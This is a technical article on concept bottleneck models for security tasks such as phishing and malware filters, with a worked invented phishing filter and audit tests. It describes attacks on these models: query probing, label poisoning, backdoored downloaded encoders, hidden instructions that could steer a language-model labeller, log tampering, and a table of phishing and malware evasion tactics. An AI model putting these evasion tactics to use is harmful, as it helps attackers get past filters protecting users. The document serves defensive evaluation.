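# Concept bottleneck models in security-sensitive AI systems: validation, adversarial testing and field evidence

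## How a concept bottleneck model works and where it can be attacked

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that decides in two steps. It first scores an input on a list of human-readable concepts, which for an email might include "puts the reader under time pressure" or "asks the reader to open an attachment". It then computes its decision from those scores alone. Most of the research concerns images, chiefly photographs of birds and medical scans, but the design is also appealing for malware detection, phishing filters, fraud screening and the safety filters around language models, where analysts often have to justify a decision afterwards. Systems in these fields also usually face attackers who try to cause wrong decisions.

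An organisation that adopts a CBM for security-sensitive work may want robustness, meaning that the decision withstands an attacker, or auditability, meaning that the stored record of a case shows why the model decided as it did. A model can have one of these properties without the other.

### The two stages

With x for the input, c for the list of concept scores and y for the decision, the model is

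c = g(x),  y = f(c).

The function g, the concept encoder, is usually a deep neural network whose inner workings nobody can read. The function f, the label predictor, is usually a linear formula with one weight per concept. Scores may be soft (any value from 0 to 1) or hard (only 0 or 1). Hard scores pass on only the presence or absence of each concept, and Park (2026) notes in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that this often reduces accuracy somewhat.

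Researchers were building models that predict from human-understandable concepts before the term "concept bottleneck model" existed. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable facial traits, such as a moustache or a round jaw. A final classifier compared the trait scores of two photographs and judged whether they showed the same person. The trait scores cut the error on a standard benchmark by about 24% compared with the best earlier result, although the accuracy of individual trait classifiers ranged from 64% for wavy hair to 95% for smiling. Face verification is loosely a security task, but the researchers were trying to handle variation in pose, expression and lighting, not impostors. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling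 (2009) used 85 attributes to recognise kinds of animal for which the system had no training images, only a description.

Neural networks that go straight from pixels to label soon overtook both systems in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) brought the two-stage design back into general use with *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They gave a simple method for converting an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a training penalty when a neuron's output differs from a human annotation of its concept. They tested it on knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the best CBMs graded arthritis slightly better than the ordinary network (a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a scale from 0 to 3). On the birds, the best CBM misidentified 19.9% of photographs,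 compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network, although it got only about 3% of the individual concepts wrong.

The literature has grown quickly since. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 works, two from 2020 and fifty from 2025. More than 80% of the works used only images. Anyone assessing a CBM for network traffic or email therefore has to draw much of the evidence from research on images, such as bird photographs, and should say so.

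### Three ways to train it, and one assumption

Training needs examples that carry both a decision label and a label for every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f learns to predict the decision from the human concept labels. The two parts meet only when the model goes into use, and f then receives g's imperfect scores instead of the clean labels it learned from.
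- In sequential training, g learns first. Engineers then freeze it and train f on the scores that g actually produces.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising (error on the decision) + λ × (error on the concepts). As λ approaches 0 the model becomes an ordinary network with no regard for the concepts; as λ grows very large it approaches the sequential version.

On the birds, joint training gave the 19.9% error quoted above, while independent and sequential training gave about 24%. But in joint training, the error on the decision can also change the concept scores, so that the "wing colour" score comes to include other information that helps identify the species. Researchers call this leakage. When Koh and colleagues set λ very low on the x-rays, replacing the model's scores with the true values made its grading slightly worse, which would be very unlikely if the scores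 had measured the concepts they were named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) goes further and reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. For a system that has to withstand an audit, the four-point gain in accuracy may not be worth the risk of leakage.

All three regimes assume that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the correct label, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. If two emails receive identical concept scores and only one is phishing, no label predictor can classify both correctly. To separate them, the encoder would have to put information into the scores that the named concepts do not cover. In ordinary use, the damage depends on how often such pairs occur, but an attacker can write every phishing email to get the same scores as a legitimate one.

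### What is and is not a concept bottleneck model

Several neighbouring designs share the vocabulary of concepts and explanations without offering the same structure.

The nearest is the post-hoc CBM, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed as a way round the cost of annotation. They took a network that somebody had already trained, left it frozen, and found a direction in its internal representation for each concept, using as few as 50 pairs of example images. A concept's score is the input's position along that direction, and a sparse linear formula turns the scores into a decision. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. A hybrid version recovered most of the loss, reaching 68.0%, by adding a second predictor that reads the network's internal representation directly:

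decision score = f(c) + r(internal representation).

The term r bypasses the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that it affected predictions mainly where the concept part was wrong. This is reassuring for accuracy but less reassuring for an audit, because the concept scores do not account for the outcome in those cases. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), such a bypass reduces faithfulness to the bottleneck. Under the definition used here, the hybrid is not a CBM.

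Even without the bypass, good accuracy is weak evidence that a post-hoc CBM's scores measure the concepts they are named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random ones, which have no meaning. Models built on real concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions. Enough random directions preserve most of the information in the original representation, and the label predictor learns to use it.

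Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a prototype network, which compares parts of an image with typical parts learned from the training pictures and classifies the image by adding up the similarities. It needs only a label for the whole image, so nobody names or checks the parts. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the stored parts in a later network of this family with pieces of car photographs. The network still classified bird species with 85% accuracy, and its last layer was just as readable as before. CBMs have the advantage that people fix the meaning of each concept beforehand, but they rely on the same kind of unreadable encoder.

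*Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes a self-explaining network that computes θ(x)·h(x), where h(x) is a set of concept scores and θ(x) is a set of weights that another network produces for each input. Training discourages the weights from changing abruptly between similar inputs, but they do change. A linear CBM uses the same weights for every input, so an auditor can inspect them once, whereas an auditor of a self-explaining network has to inspect the weights for each input. In the usual version, the network also learns its own concepts, and people have to guess what they mean from examples.

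After-the-fact explanations estimate which features of an input mattered to a model, without changing the model. The best-known methods are LIME and SHAP, and *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to manipulate both. These explanations only approximate the model, whereas a CBM's concept scores are part of its computation, so changing a score changes the output by a known amount. Reading concepts out of an already trained network is also less accurate than using a bottleneck. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues got about 9% of concepts wrong that way, compared with 3% with a bottleneck.

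### A small phishing filter

The following filter is invented, and much too small for real use, but its arithmetic is the arithmetic of any CBM with a linear label predictor. It scores an email on three soft concepts: time pressure, a request to open an attachment, and operational tone, meaning the flat manner of routine business mail. It then computes

logit = −2 + 2.0 × time pressure + 2.5 × attachment request − 1.5 × operational tone,

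and converts the logit to a probability of phishing with the usual logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The filter blocks anything above 0.5. A message arrives with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1.

| Case | Time pressure | Attachment request | Operational tone | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on arrival | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Attachment request set to 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.41 |
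| Operational tone raised to 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Time pressure lowered to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Smallest combined change | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.30 | about 0 | about 0.50 |

An attacker who knows the four numbers in the formula can work out which concept scores to change. Removing the attachment request is enough to get the message through, but perfecting the business prose is not if the other two scores stay the same. Spreading the change over all three concepts requires a smaller overall change than either. The shortest distance to the threshold is the logit divided by the length of the weight vector, 1.65/√12.5, or about 0.47. These calculations assume that the attacker can set concept scores at will, but a real sender can change only the words and has to find some that make the encoder produce the intended scores.

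### Where an attacker can reach the filter

The sender controls the input but may know very little about the model. *From Models to Services* (2026) classifies attackers of hosted AI models by their access, and one class is a user who can only submit queries and see the answers, up to some limit. To attack the phishing filter, that user opens an account behind it and sees which test messages arrive. If the service also displays its concept scores for transparency, the user learns which part of the message to rewrite. A white-box attacker, who has the architecture and weights, can do the whole search offline. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, accordingly treats the concept layer as an attack surface in its own right. The usual aim is to get a phishing message delivered, but a sender might also want to block a competitor's invoices or falsify the model's stated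 reasons without changing its decision.

Attackers can also target the training labels, and a CBM has more of these than an ordinary classifier. Here, each message has three concept labels as well as the verdict. Annotators can corrupt them, and so can users whose "report phishing" clicks feed the next round of training. Without knowing the model's weights, someone who knows the labelling guidelines can teach the encoder, for example, that "please see the attached invoice" is not an attachment request. Consistent errors probably do more harm than numerous ones. On synthetic images, Schmalwasser and colleagues flipped 25% of the concept labels at random, and the model still learned the concepts with 98% accuracy because random errors cancel out. Labels from an automatic labeller, which tended to repeat the same mistakes, reduced accuracy to between 56% and 58% in one type of model. The experiment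 did not involve an attacker, but an attacker would choose to repeat the same mistakes.

Most organisations download a language encoder rather than train one from scratch. The supplier, or anyone who tampered with the encoder before it reached the buyer, may know it completely without knowing the concepts and weights that the buyer will add. *From Models to Services* classes control over training data, checkpoints and loading code as supply-chain attacks. The attacker's likely goal is a backdoor that lets the encoder behave normally until a chosen phrase appears, then makes it score every concept as harmless. A post-hoc CBM is particularly exposed because its builders leave the downloaded network unchanged.

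An intruder or insider with write access to the log can change the stored scores after the decision without touching the model. Suppose the filter let a message through by mistake and someone wanted the mistake to look reasonable. They could change the score for attachment request to 0. An auditor who recomputes the formula would then get −0.35, which agrees with the recorded decision to deliver. Only a fresh run of the same encoder version on the original message, or a log that reveals tampering, would expose the edit. According to *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), the reasoning traces of AI agents have strong value as evidence against error and unintended drift, but none against an adversary who controls the component that produces them. The same applies to concept scores, because an attacker may have fooled or replaced the encoder that produces them.

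The remaining point of attack is the reviewer, the analyst who can overrule a score and have the filter recompute its decision. An attacker may bribe the reviewer, steal the reviewer's account, or write the message so that a tired person reads the attachment request as routine. These attacks require little knowledge of the model. Changing one score from 0.8 to 0 lowers the probability from 0.84 to 0.41 and releases the message, and the log records the change as a reviewer's judgement. Most of the experiments in which corrections improved accuracy assumed that the reviewer supplies the true value.

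### What would refute each claim

A robustness claim has to specify an attacker, the changes that attacker may make, and the error rate that the model will not exceed. For the phishing filter, the claim might be that senders who can test a hundred messages and rewrite the text freely will get no more than 2% of working phishing emails through. A measured rate above 2% would refute it. Only emails that still work as phishing count, because the attacker gains nothing by getting a harmless one through.

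The bottleneck alone gives little reason to expect a CBM to be robust. Baniecki and Biecek point out that many people believe interpretable designs are robust, but nobody has tested this comprehensively. Knab and colleagues conclude that CBMs largely inherit their resistance to adversarial changes from the encoder. The most encouraging early result comes from a test with changed image backgrounds, not a deliberate attack. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained CBM. They warned that the benefit depends on the concepts and the kind of shift, and that an arbitrary list of concepts should not be expected to help. Shuffling backgrounds is also a much milder test than having an attacker search for the most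 damaging one.

To claim that a model is auditable is to claim that the record is sufficient to explain the decision. This claim can fail in several ways. The stored scores may not reproduce the stored decision, as in a hybrid model with a bypass around the concepts. The score for "attachment request" may be high when competent readers find no request in the message. Or an attacker may be able to change the scores without changing the facts they describe. *Factor Graph-based Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) defines attacks of this last kind, which delete a concept from the explanation, insert an irrelevant one, or do both, without changing the decision. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2022) demonstrates deletions and insertions on images.

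In the phishing filter, such a deletion could produce the case with time pressure at 0.2. The message is as urgent as before, but the altered wording has misled the encoder. The filter still blocks the message, at 0.56, so its decision is robust to the change, but its record wrongly shows no urgency. If the phisher instead drops the attachment and asks the reader to ring a telephone number, the encoder correctly scores attachment request at 0, the logit falls to −0.35 and the filter delivers the message. The filter has failed, although its log accurately records the reason.

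## Choosing concepts for a task with an adversary

The phishing filter delivered the telephone message because its designers had not included a concept for requests to call a number. A reviewer cannot correct this omission, because a missing concept has no score to change. In a security task, designers also have to ask whether an attacker can change a concept and still carry out the attack.

### Where concepts come from

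Knab and colleagues separate what a concept means from how a model detects it in data. "Credential request" may mean that a message tries to obtain the reader's password, while the model mostly detects the word "password". An attacker can then write "sign-in details" instead, or put the word in an image, without changing the request. The meaning and the detection can also come from different sources, for example when an analyst writes the list of concepts and a language model labels the examples.

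Expert annotation is the most expensive source. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that its cost grows in proportion to the number of concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) trained a phishing CBM with only six concepts on 6,384 concept labels, enough for roughly a thousand emails. Experts also disagree, especially when judging someone's intentions. For *Forensic Schema for Psychological Manipulation in Cyber Fraud* (2026), two annotators trained in digital forensics looked for manipulation cues in 228 fraud reports. Their average Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.68. It fell to 0.48 for "liking" and 0.49 for "reciprocity", although each of these cues occurred in fewer than 30 reports, too few for a stable figure. Anyone who labels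 examples, writes the guidelines or can edit the label file could tamper with the annotations.

A language model can write the list of concepts and label the examples for little more than the price of the queries. In the fraud study, it agreed with the human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other (0.69). Models agree less when the distinctions are finer. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), three models sorted 10,600 turns of charity-donation dialogues into 41 persuasion strategies. Kappa between pairs of models was 0.38 to 0.54 for the individual strategies and 0.66 to 0.75 for broad classes. An expert confirmed 84 of 100 labels, but could see the model's answers while checking them.

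Agreement between models can also hide errors. Five models labelled prompts as phishing or harmless for *GuardPhish* (2026) and agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.91), but their individual false positive rates ranged from about 5% to 26%. A majority vote of the same five models set the final labels, so any mistake that three of them shared became the final label. A labelling model's supplier or whoever writes its prompt could tamper with the labels. The sender of an email could too, by hiding instructions in the text that the model may follow.

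The third option is to discover concepts from data by finding recurring patterns inside a trained network and then naming them. This needs few human labels. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a model marks each named concept as present or absent in a selection of images, drawn from up to 500 in which the pattern is active. Training ignores unlabelled image-concept pairs, so a name may fit the images the model inspected but fit others badly. Knab and colleagues add that discovered sets can run to hundreds or thousands of features, too many for a person to inspect easily. Anyone who can add examples to the data can also influence which concepts the method discovers. For a mail filter, this includes anyone who can send email.

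Skirzyński and colleagues compared several of these sources under controlled conditions. They generated pictures of fictional robots of two types, with a known rule linking body parts to type. The training pictures contained six of ten possible foot shapes and the test pictures all ten. An ordinary network classified 88% of the test robots correctly. The standard CBM's accuracy depended on the concept set, both before and after the researchers replaced uncertain scores with true values:

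| Concept set | Accuracy with the model's scores | Accuracy with true values |
|---|---|---|
| The concepts in the rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Concepts that annotators would list from the training sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP, a model that matches text to images | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts chosen by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

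The annotators' list did not include the four unseen foot shapes. Even with every listed concept corrected, the CBM correctly classified only 77% of the robots with those feet, compared with 92% of the others. A new attack technique could cause the same kind of failure.

Replacing the model's concept scores with correct values lowered its accuracy with all three automated concept sets, two based on CLIP and one listed by a language model. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers rounded the model's own scores to 0 or 1, so the model had been relying on information leaked through the exact values. The automated sets took little effort to produce, but an auditor could not assume that their scores measured only the named concepts.

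### Testing whether the set is sufficient

The simplest way to test whether a set of concepts is sufficient is to train a classifier on the true concept labels, without the encoder. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) does this with a linear classifier, which shows how well the concepts could predict the class if the encoder made no mistakes. The 112 bird concepts predict the species perfectly, so the researchers cut them to 22 to create an insufficient set, and likewise cut 85 animal concepts to 9. The full animal set is sufficient by construction because each species has its own fixed profile of concepts, but phishing emails have no such profile.

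Matched pairs of emails would make a harder test. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) describes pairs of synthetic emails, one legitimate and one phishing, about the same scenario and in a similar tone. Some of the legitimate emails contain typical phishing cues. An evaluator could label the concepts in every email and count the pairs in which both emails have identical labels, because no label predictor can distinguish two emails from identical concept labels.

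Other measures examine a trained model. *CBM-Bench* (2026) ranks concepts by how much the score for the correct class changes when the evaluator masks them. It then removes concepts in that order, or restores them from a blank bottleneck, and tracks performance. *ReCBM* (2026) searches for a compact set of concepts that preserves the prediction and lets the model reconstruct the rest, which the method treats as unknown rather than absent. If a few concepts carry nearly all the evidence, the model is quicker to audit, but an attacker also needs to change fewer concepts.

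*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check on concepts before training. A vision-language model scores how well each concept matches an image. The check takes the 100 highest scores, converts them to shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p. A low value means that a few concepts stand out, while equal shares would give the maximum, about 4.61. On ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the entropy using a vision-language model called SAIL was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for terms from an article on Roman law and 4.57 for random strings.

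Tapli and colleagues report that the measure clearly separates relevant concepts from Roman law terms with every vision-language model they tried, but their figures for CLIP contradict this. With CLIP, the relevant concepts scored 4.479 and the Roman law terms 4.480, where a lower score means a better match. On the bird photographs, the Roman law terms scored as a better match (4.422) than the human-annotated bird attributes (4.456). Tapli and colleagues did not test the measure on email or malware.

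Their other finding is more useful to an evaluator. Many recent CBMs compute concept scores as a linear function of a frozen network's representation z, and then compute the decision as a linear function of those scores:

W_f(W_c z) = (W_f W_c)z.

If a concept bottleneck model maps inputs to concepts and concepts to labels linearly, the two steps amount to one linear classifier, and the names of the concepts hardly matter. On ImageNet100, such a model exceeded 85% accuracy with random strings as its concepts. With a non-linear step in the encoder, accuracy did depend on the concepts, and an irrelevant set lowered it by about 25 points. The extra step also reduced accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%, though training the model to imitate an ordinary classifier recovered about three points. Evaluators can run the same check by retraining their model with a meaningless concept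 list. If accuracy barely falls, the model's accuracy with the real list is not evidence that the list is sufficient.

For network traffic there is a dedicated measure. In 2026, Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst, in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, examined three models that other researchers had already explained through concepts. One detects distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a service with traffic, using concepts such as "high request rates" and "protocol anomalies". The method records the model's internal representation of each input, finds a direction in that representation for each concept, and projects the representations onto the space that those directions span. Completeness is then

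κ = variance of the projections / total variance.

κ matched the known answer on synthetic data without noise, but fell as noise or the number of dimensions increased. On the real models, with 5,000 inputs each and 3,096 dimensions, κ was 12.7% for DDoS detection (10 concepts), 8.7% for congestion control (8 concepts) and 13.3% for choosing video quality (16 concepts).

Niedermayer and colleagues attribute these low values to the large number of dimensions and offer a second measure, τ*. This is the largest share of total variance that the concepts can still cover almost completely when only the largest components of variation are kept. They call 50–70% "moderate" and 70–90% "substantial". The congestion control model scored about 76%. The other two scored roughly 58% and 63%, though the text and the figure differ on which model got which score.

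Eight random directions should do about as well on the second measure as eight named concepts, because any eight directions, projected onto the eight largest components, will normally span them. This measure therefore needs a random control as much as accuracy does. Niedermayer and colleagues also concede that a measure based on variance may miss features that vary little but decide the outcome. In DDoS detection, "low-and-slow attack indicators" ranked as the most important concept under κ, whereas "high request rates" gained importance under τ*. The researchers count this in favour of τ*, partly because slow attacks are less common, but an attacker can choose to use a slow attack.

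Contradictions among the listed concepts may also indicate that one is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from 28,000 news headlines, some of them sarcastic. Positive and negative sentiment were inversely related, yet both increased with the intensity of sentiment. A model with concepts only for positive and negative sentiment cannot account for that pattern. The test compares the CBM's concepts with features that a second network learns without labels, weights each by its effect on the decision, and looks for conflicting signs in the relationships between them.

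Across 600 synthetic datasets, the conflict score was higher when the hidden concept opposed the known relationships. The CBM was also less accurate in those cases than when the hidden concept reinforced them, while an ordinary network was about equally accurate in both. Adding the missing concept reduced the conflict in the sarcasm task and in telling gulls from terns, but the reductions were barely significant (p = 0.049 in each). A missing concept unrelated to the known ones would create no such conflict, so a low score does not prove that the concept list is complete.

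### What it costs to change a concept

All of these tests use existing data, but an attacker will write new messages after the filter is in place. The attacker can either change the fact that a concept describes or keep the fact and hide it from the encoder. Evading the concept takes only as much effort as the easier of the two.

Attackers can change urgent wording with almost no effort. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used language models to turn real emails into 23,100 variants, and *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) describes rewording phishing emails to get past standard detectors. Removing the urgency may even help the attacker. *AgentPhishing* (2026) reports 51 missed detections in 180 tests of language-model email agents, and the agents were less likely to miss emails that used urgency (correlation −0.20) or authority (−0.15). These correlations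 are weak and do not show that the wording caused the difference.

A phishing attacker needs something from the email's reader, such as a click, a password or a payment. The attacker can disguise that request but cannot drop it without giving up the attack. Malware likewise has surface features that an attacker can change and behaviour that the attack requires. The estimates of attacker effort below are judgements about how such attacks work, not measurements, and a team hired to attack the system should replace them with hours spent and success rates.

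| Concept | How an attacker might change it | What the attacker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Email: urgent wording | Rewrite the text | Perhaps some hurried victims |
| Email: request to open an attachment | Use a link or telephone number instead | Some effort |
| Email: request for a credential | Drop the request | The credential |
| Email: request for a credential | Move the request into an image or onto a linked page | Little, if the encoder reads only the message text |
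| Malware: suspicious names or text in the file | Rename or scramble them | Almost nothing |
| Malware: few signs of ordinary software | Add unused code from harmless programs | Almost nothing |
| Ransomware: encrypts the user's files | Encrypt fewer files, or work more slowly | Speed and leverage over the victim |
| Spyware: sends data to an outside server | Send it through a popular cloud service | Little, if the encoder checks only the address |

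An evaluator can test a filter by setting every concept the attacker can easily change to the attacker's preferred value. In the small phishing filter, these concepts are time pressure and operational tone. With time pressure at 0, operational tone at 1 and the attachment request at its maximum, the logit is −2 + 2.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which gives a phishing probability of 0.27. The filter therefore cannot block a calm, businesslike message, even when its attachment request scores the maximum.

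Raising the weight on attachment requests above 3.5 would close this gap, but the filter would then block every calm, businesslike email with a clear attachment request, including genuine invoices. Concepts that are hard for attackers to evade are often common in legitimate mail. The designers need another concept to distinguish attacks from legitimate mail, such as whether the sender has a verified history with the recipient. They should also be wary of concepts that count as evidence of innocence, because an attacker can add a polite sign-off or a block of harmless code without weakening the attack.

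Bogani and colleagues chose their six concepts to suit the participants in a user study, not to resist attackers. Four of them ("problem alert", "time pressure", "update notification" and "operational tone") depend mainly on what the sender chooses to write. Only "attachment interaction" and "reply request" describe something the reader has to do. The model reached 92.3% test accuracy on emails whose authors were not trying to evade it.

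### How many concepts, and what kind of label predictor

A longer list of concepts is more likely to be sufficient, but it takes more work to label and review. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to avoid overburdening their participants. A longer list also creates more chances for error. If each score is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, 11% of records with six concepts contain at least one error, compared with 42% of records with 27 concepts and 90% with 112. Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model that checked Sudoku boards against 27 rules. Blurring the images made each rule detector only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

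A long list of concepts also makes a manipulation easier to hide. The phishing message had a logit of 1.65, and the absolute values of the filter's three weights add up to 6. Moving every score by 0.275 in the attacker's favour therefore brings the message to the threshold, and a reviewer might notice changes of that size. With 100 concepts, each with a weight of 0.5, the same effect takes a shift of only 0.033 per score, which is too small for anyone to notice. This assumes that an attacker can move all the scores at once, and only an attack on the real encoder can show whether that is possible. Hard scores block such small shifts unless a score is already close to its cut-off.

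A linear label predictor is easy to audit, but it only adds up evidence, and some security rules depend on combinations of concepts. For example, a request for a password is normal on the organisation's own login page but suspicious elsewhere. Designers can keep the linear formula and add a combined concept, such as "requests a credential at an unfamiliar address", or they can use explicit rules, which remain readable if there are few of them. A small neural network can learn combinations that nobody thought to list, but auditors would have a second unreadable component to test, and attackers would have more unexpected combinations to look for. A linear formula with a few combined concepts is probably the safer choice for a first deployment.

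### A concept sheet

Before anyone labels data, the designers should write down what each concept means and what the system will do when the encoder cannot score it. Knab and colleagues warn that a score of zero can mean weak evidence, definite absence or no information. Suppose the phishing filter's encoder cannot read the part of a message that might contain an attachment request. If the system stores 0, the logit is −0.35 and the filter delivers the message, but if the true score is 1, the logit is 2.15 and the filter should have blocked it. The system should store "unknown" and calculate the result for both scores.

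The following sheet is for an invented concept, "credential request". Its agreement figures are also invented, but they show the calculation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The message tries to make the reader disclose a password, one-time code or other login secret, whether by reply, on a linked page or by telephone. |
| What the encoder reads | Subject, body, text inside images, and the first page behind each link. |
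| Positive cases | "Confirm your password to keep your mailbox." "Read us the six-digit code when we ring." A shared-document notice whose link opens a login form. |
| Borderline cases | A password-reset email that the reader requested: label present, because the concept describes the request and not its honesty. A warning never to share a password: absent. A link to a public page with an optional login button: absent. |
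| Labelling agreement | Two analysts label 200 emails separately. Both mark 36 as present and 150 as absent, and they disagree on 14 (8 marked present only by the first analyst, 6 only by the second). Raw agreement is 93%, chance agreement 66%, and kappa (0.93 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.79. They discuss the 14 emails, revise the definition and repeat the test on new ones. |
| Cost to evade | High if the attacker gives up the credential. Low if the attacker can hide the request, for example behind a second link or a test that keeps automated visitors out. The attack team records the hours needed and how many altered emails still obtain a test credential. |
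| Who could tamper | Analysts, anyone who can edit the labels, the supplier of the image-reading software, and senders who show the scanner a different page from the one the reader sees. |
| If the score is unknown | Store "unknown" with the reason, never 0. Calculate the decision with the score at 0 and at 1. If both give the same decision, apply it. If they differ, hold the message for an analyst. |
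| If the score is uncertain | Treat scores between 0.3 and 0.7 in the same way until tests on fresh emails support a narrower range. |
| When to revise | When analysts find a phishing email that seeks a login secret by a route the definition does not cover, or when "unknown" becomes more frequent, since senders may be causing it deliberately. |

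## Testing whether concept scores can serve as an audit record

A concept sheet defines what a score should mean, but training can also put other information into the score. Suppose the small phishing filter receives two emails with identical text asking the reader to open an attachment. Both score 0.3 for time pressure and 0.2 for operational tone. One comes from a supplier whose many messages in the training data were all legitimate, and the other comes from an unknown address. The encoder gives the supplier's email 0.61 for attachment request and the other email 0.69.

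Supplier: −2 + 2.0 × 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.61 − 1.5 × 0.2 = −0.175, a probability of 0.46

Stranger: −2 + 2.0 × 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.69 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.025, a probability of 0.51

The filter delivers the supplier's email and blocks the stranger's, although the emails differ only in their sender. The sender is not one of the concepts, so neither record shows why the decisions differ. Both records still look complete, because applying the formula to the three stored scores gives the stored decision.

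This is leakage. The sender's identity helped predict the label, but no concept on the list represented it. The encoder could still pass it on through the concept scores without getting any concept wrong, since 0.61 and 0.69 both round to "present". An attacker who takes over the supplier's mailbox benefits from the lower score, and an analyst reading the log cannot see why the score is lower.

### How researchers found leakage

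*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* gave one of the early demonstrations that a concept score can carry information beyond its concept. The study rebuilt the knee x-ray model with one concept at a time. If a score carries only its concept, such a model should grade arthritis no better than a formula that receives the concept's true value. The formula's typical error was 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, but the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, close to the formula's, so joint training appeared to cause the scores to carry extra information.

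Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they name even when the encoder is trained first, without the decision labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained an encoder to score "is a four" and "is a five". Neither concept was present in any image, so the true concept labels could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a predictor that used the scores got 69% right, where guessing would give 50%. A soft score reflects how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary for that concept, and these distances preserved enough of the data's overall pattern to separate many odd digits from even ones.

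The problem is worse when a concept is missing. In another of their experiments, the label depended on three independent yes-or-no facts, and the CBM had concepts for only two. Given the true values of those two, an ordinary network reached an AUC of 0.875 (the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one). The jointly trained CBM reached 0.999, because its two scores also carried information about the third fact. Adding a spare, unlabelled score did not reliably remove that information from the other two.

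Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attributed leakage to insufficient concept sets and to concept predictors that were not expressive enough. Their remedies included hard scores and an encoder that predicts concepts in sequence, so each prediction can depend on earlier ones.

Other researchers asked whether the encoder uses the right part of the input. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg, even with independent training. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), the bird's eye was important for many different concepts, so a single map could look reasonable and still mislead. But saliency maps are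 only estimates, and according to the first paper, existing methods may not suit concept scores.

### Why the bottleneck does not limit the information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that these findings follow from the way CBMs are defined. Training requires each internal value z_j to predict its concept c_j, but allows z_j to contain other information too. z_j could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective, as long as it still predicted c_j.

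The missing requirement is

I(z_j ; x | c_j) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words, anyone who knows whether the concept is present should learn nothing more about the input from the score. Almudévar and colleagues build this into training with what they call a Minimal CBM. They add a small component that predicts z_j from the concept label alone, and training maximises

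log q(y | z) + β Σ log q(c_j | z_j) − γ Σ KL(p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j)).

The terms reward correct decisions and readable concepts, and penalise any difference between the value computed from the input and the value predicted from the label. The penalty uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With the bell-shaped distributions used here, it reduces to a squared distance from a fixed target, which is +3 when a yes-or-no concept is present and −3 when it is absent. In the phishing filter, this would pull the supplier's email and the stranger's email towards the same value.

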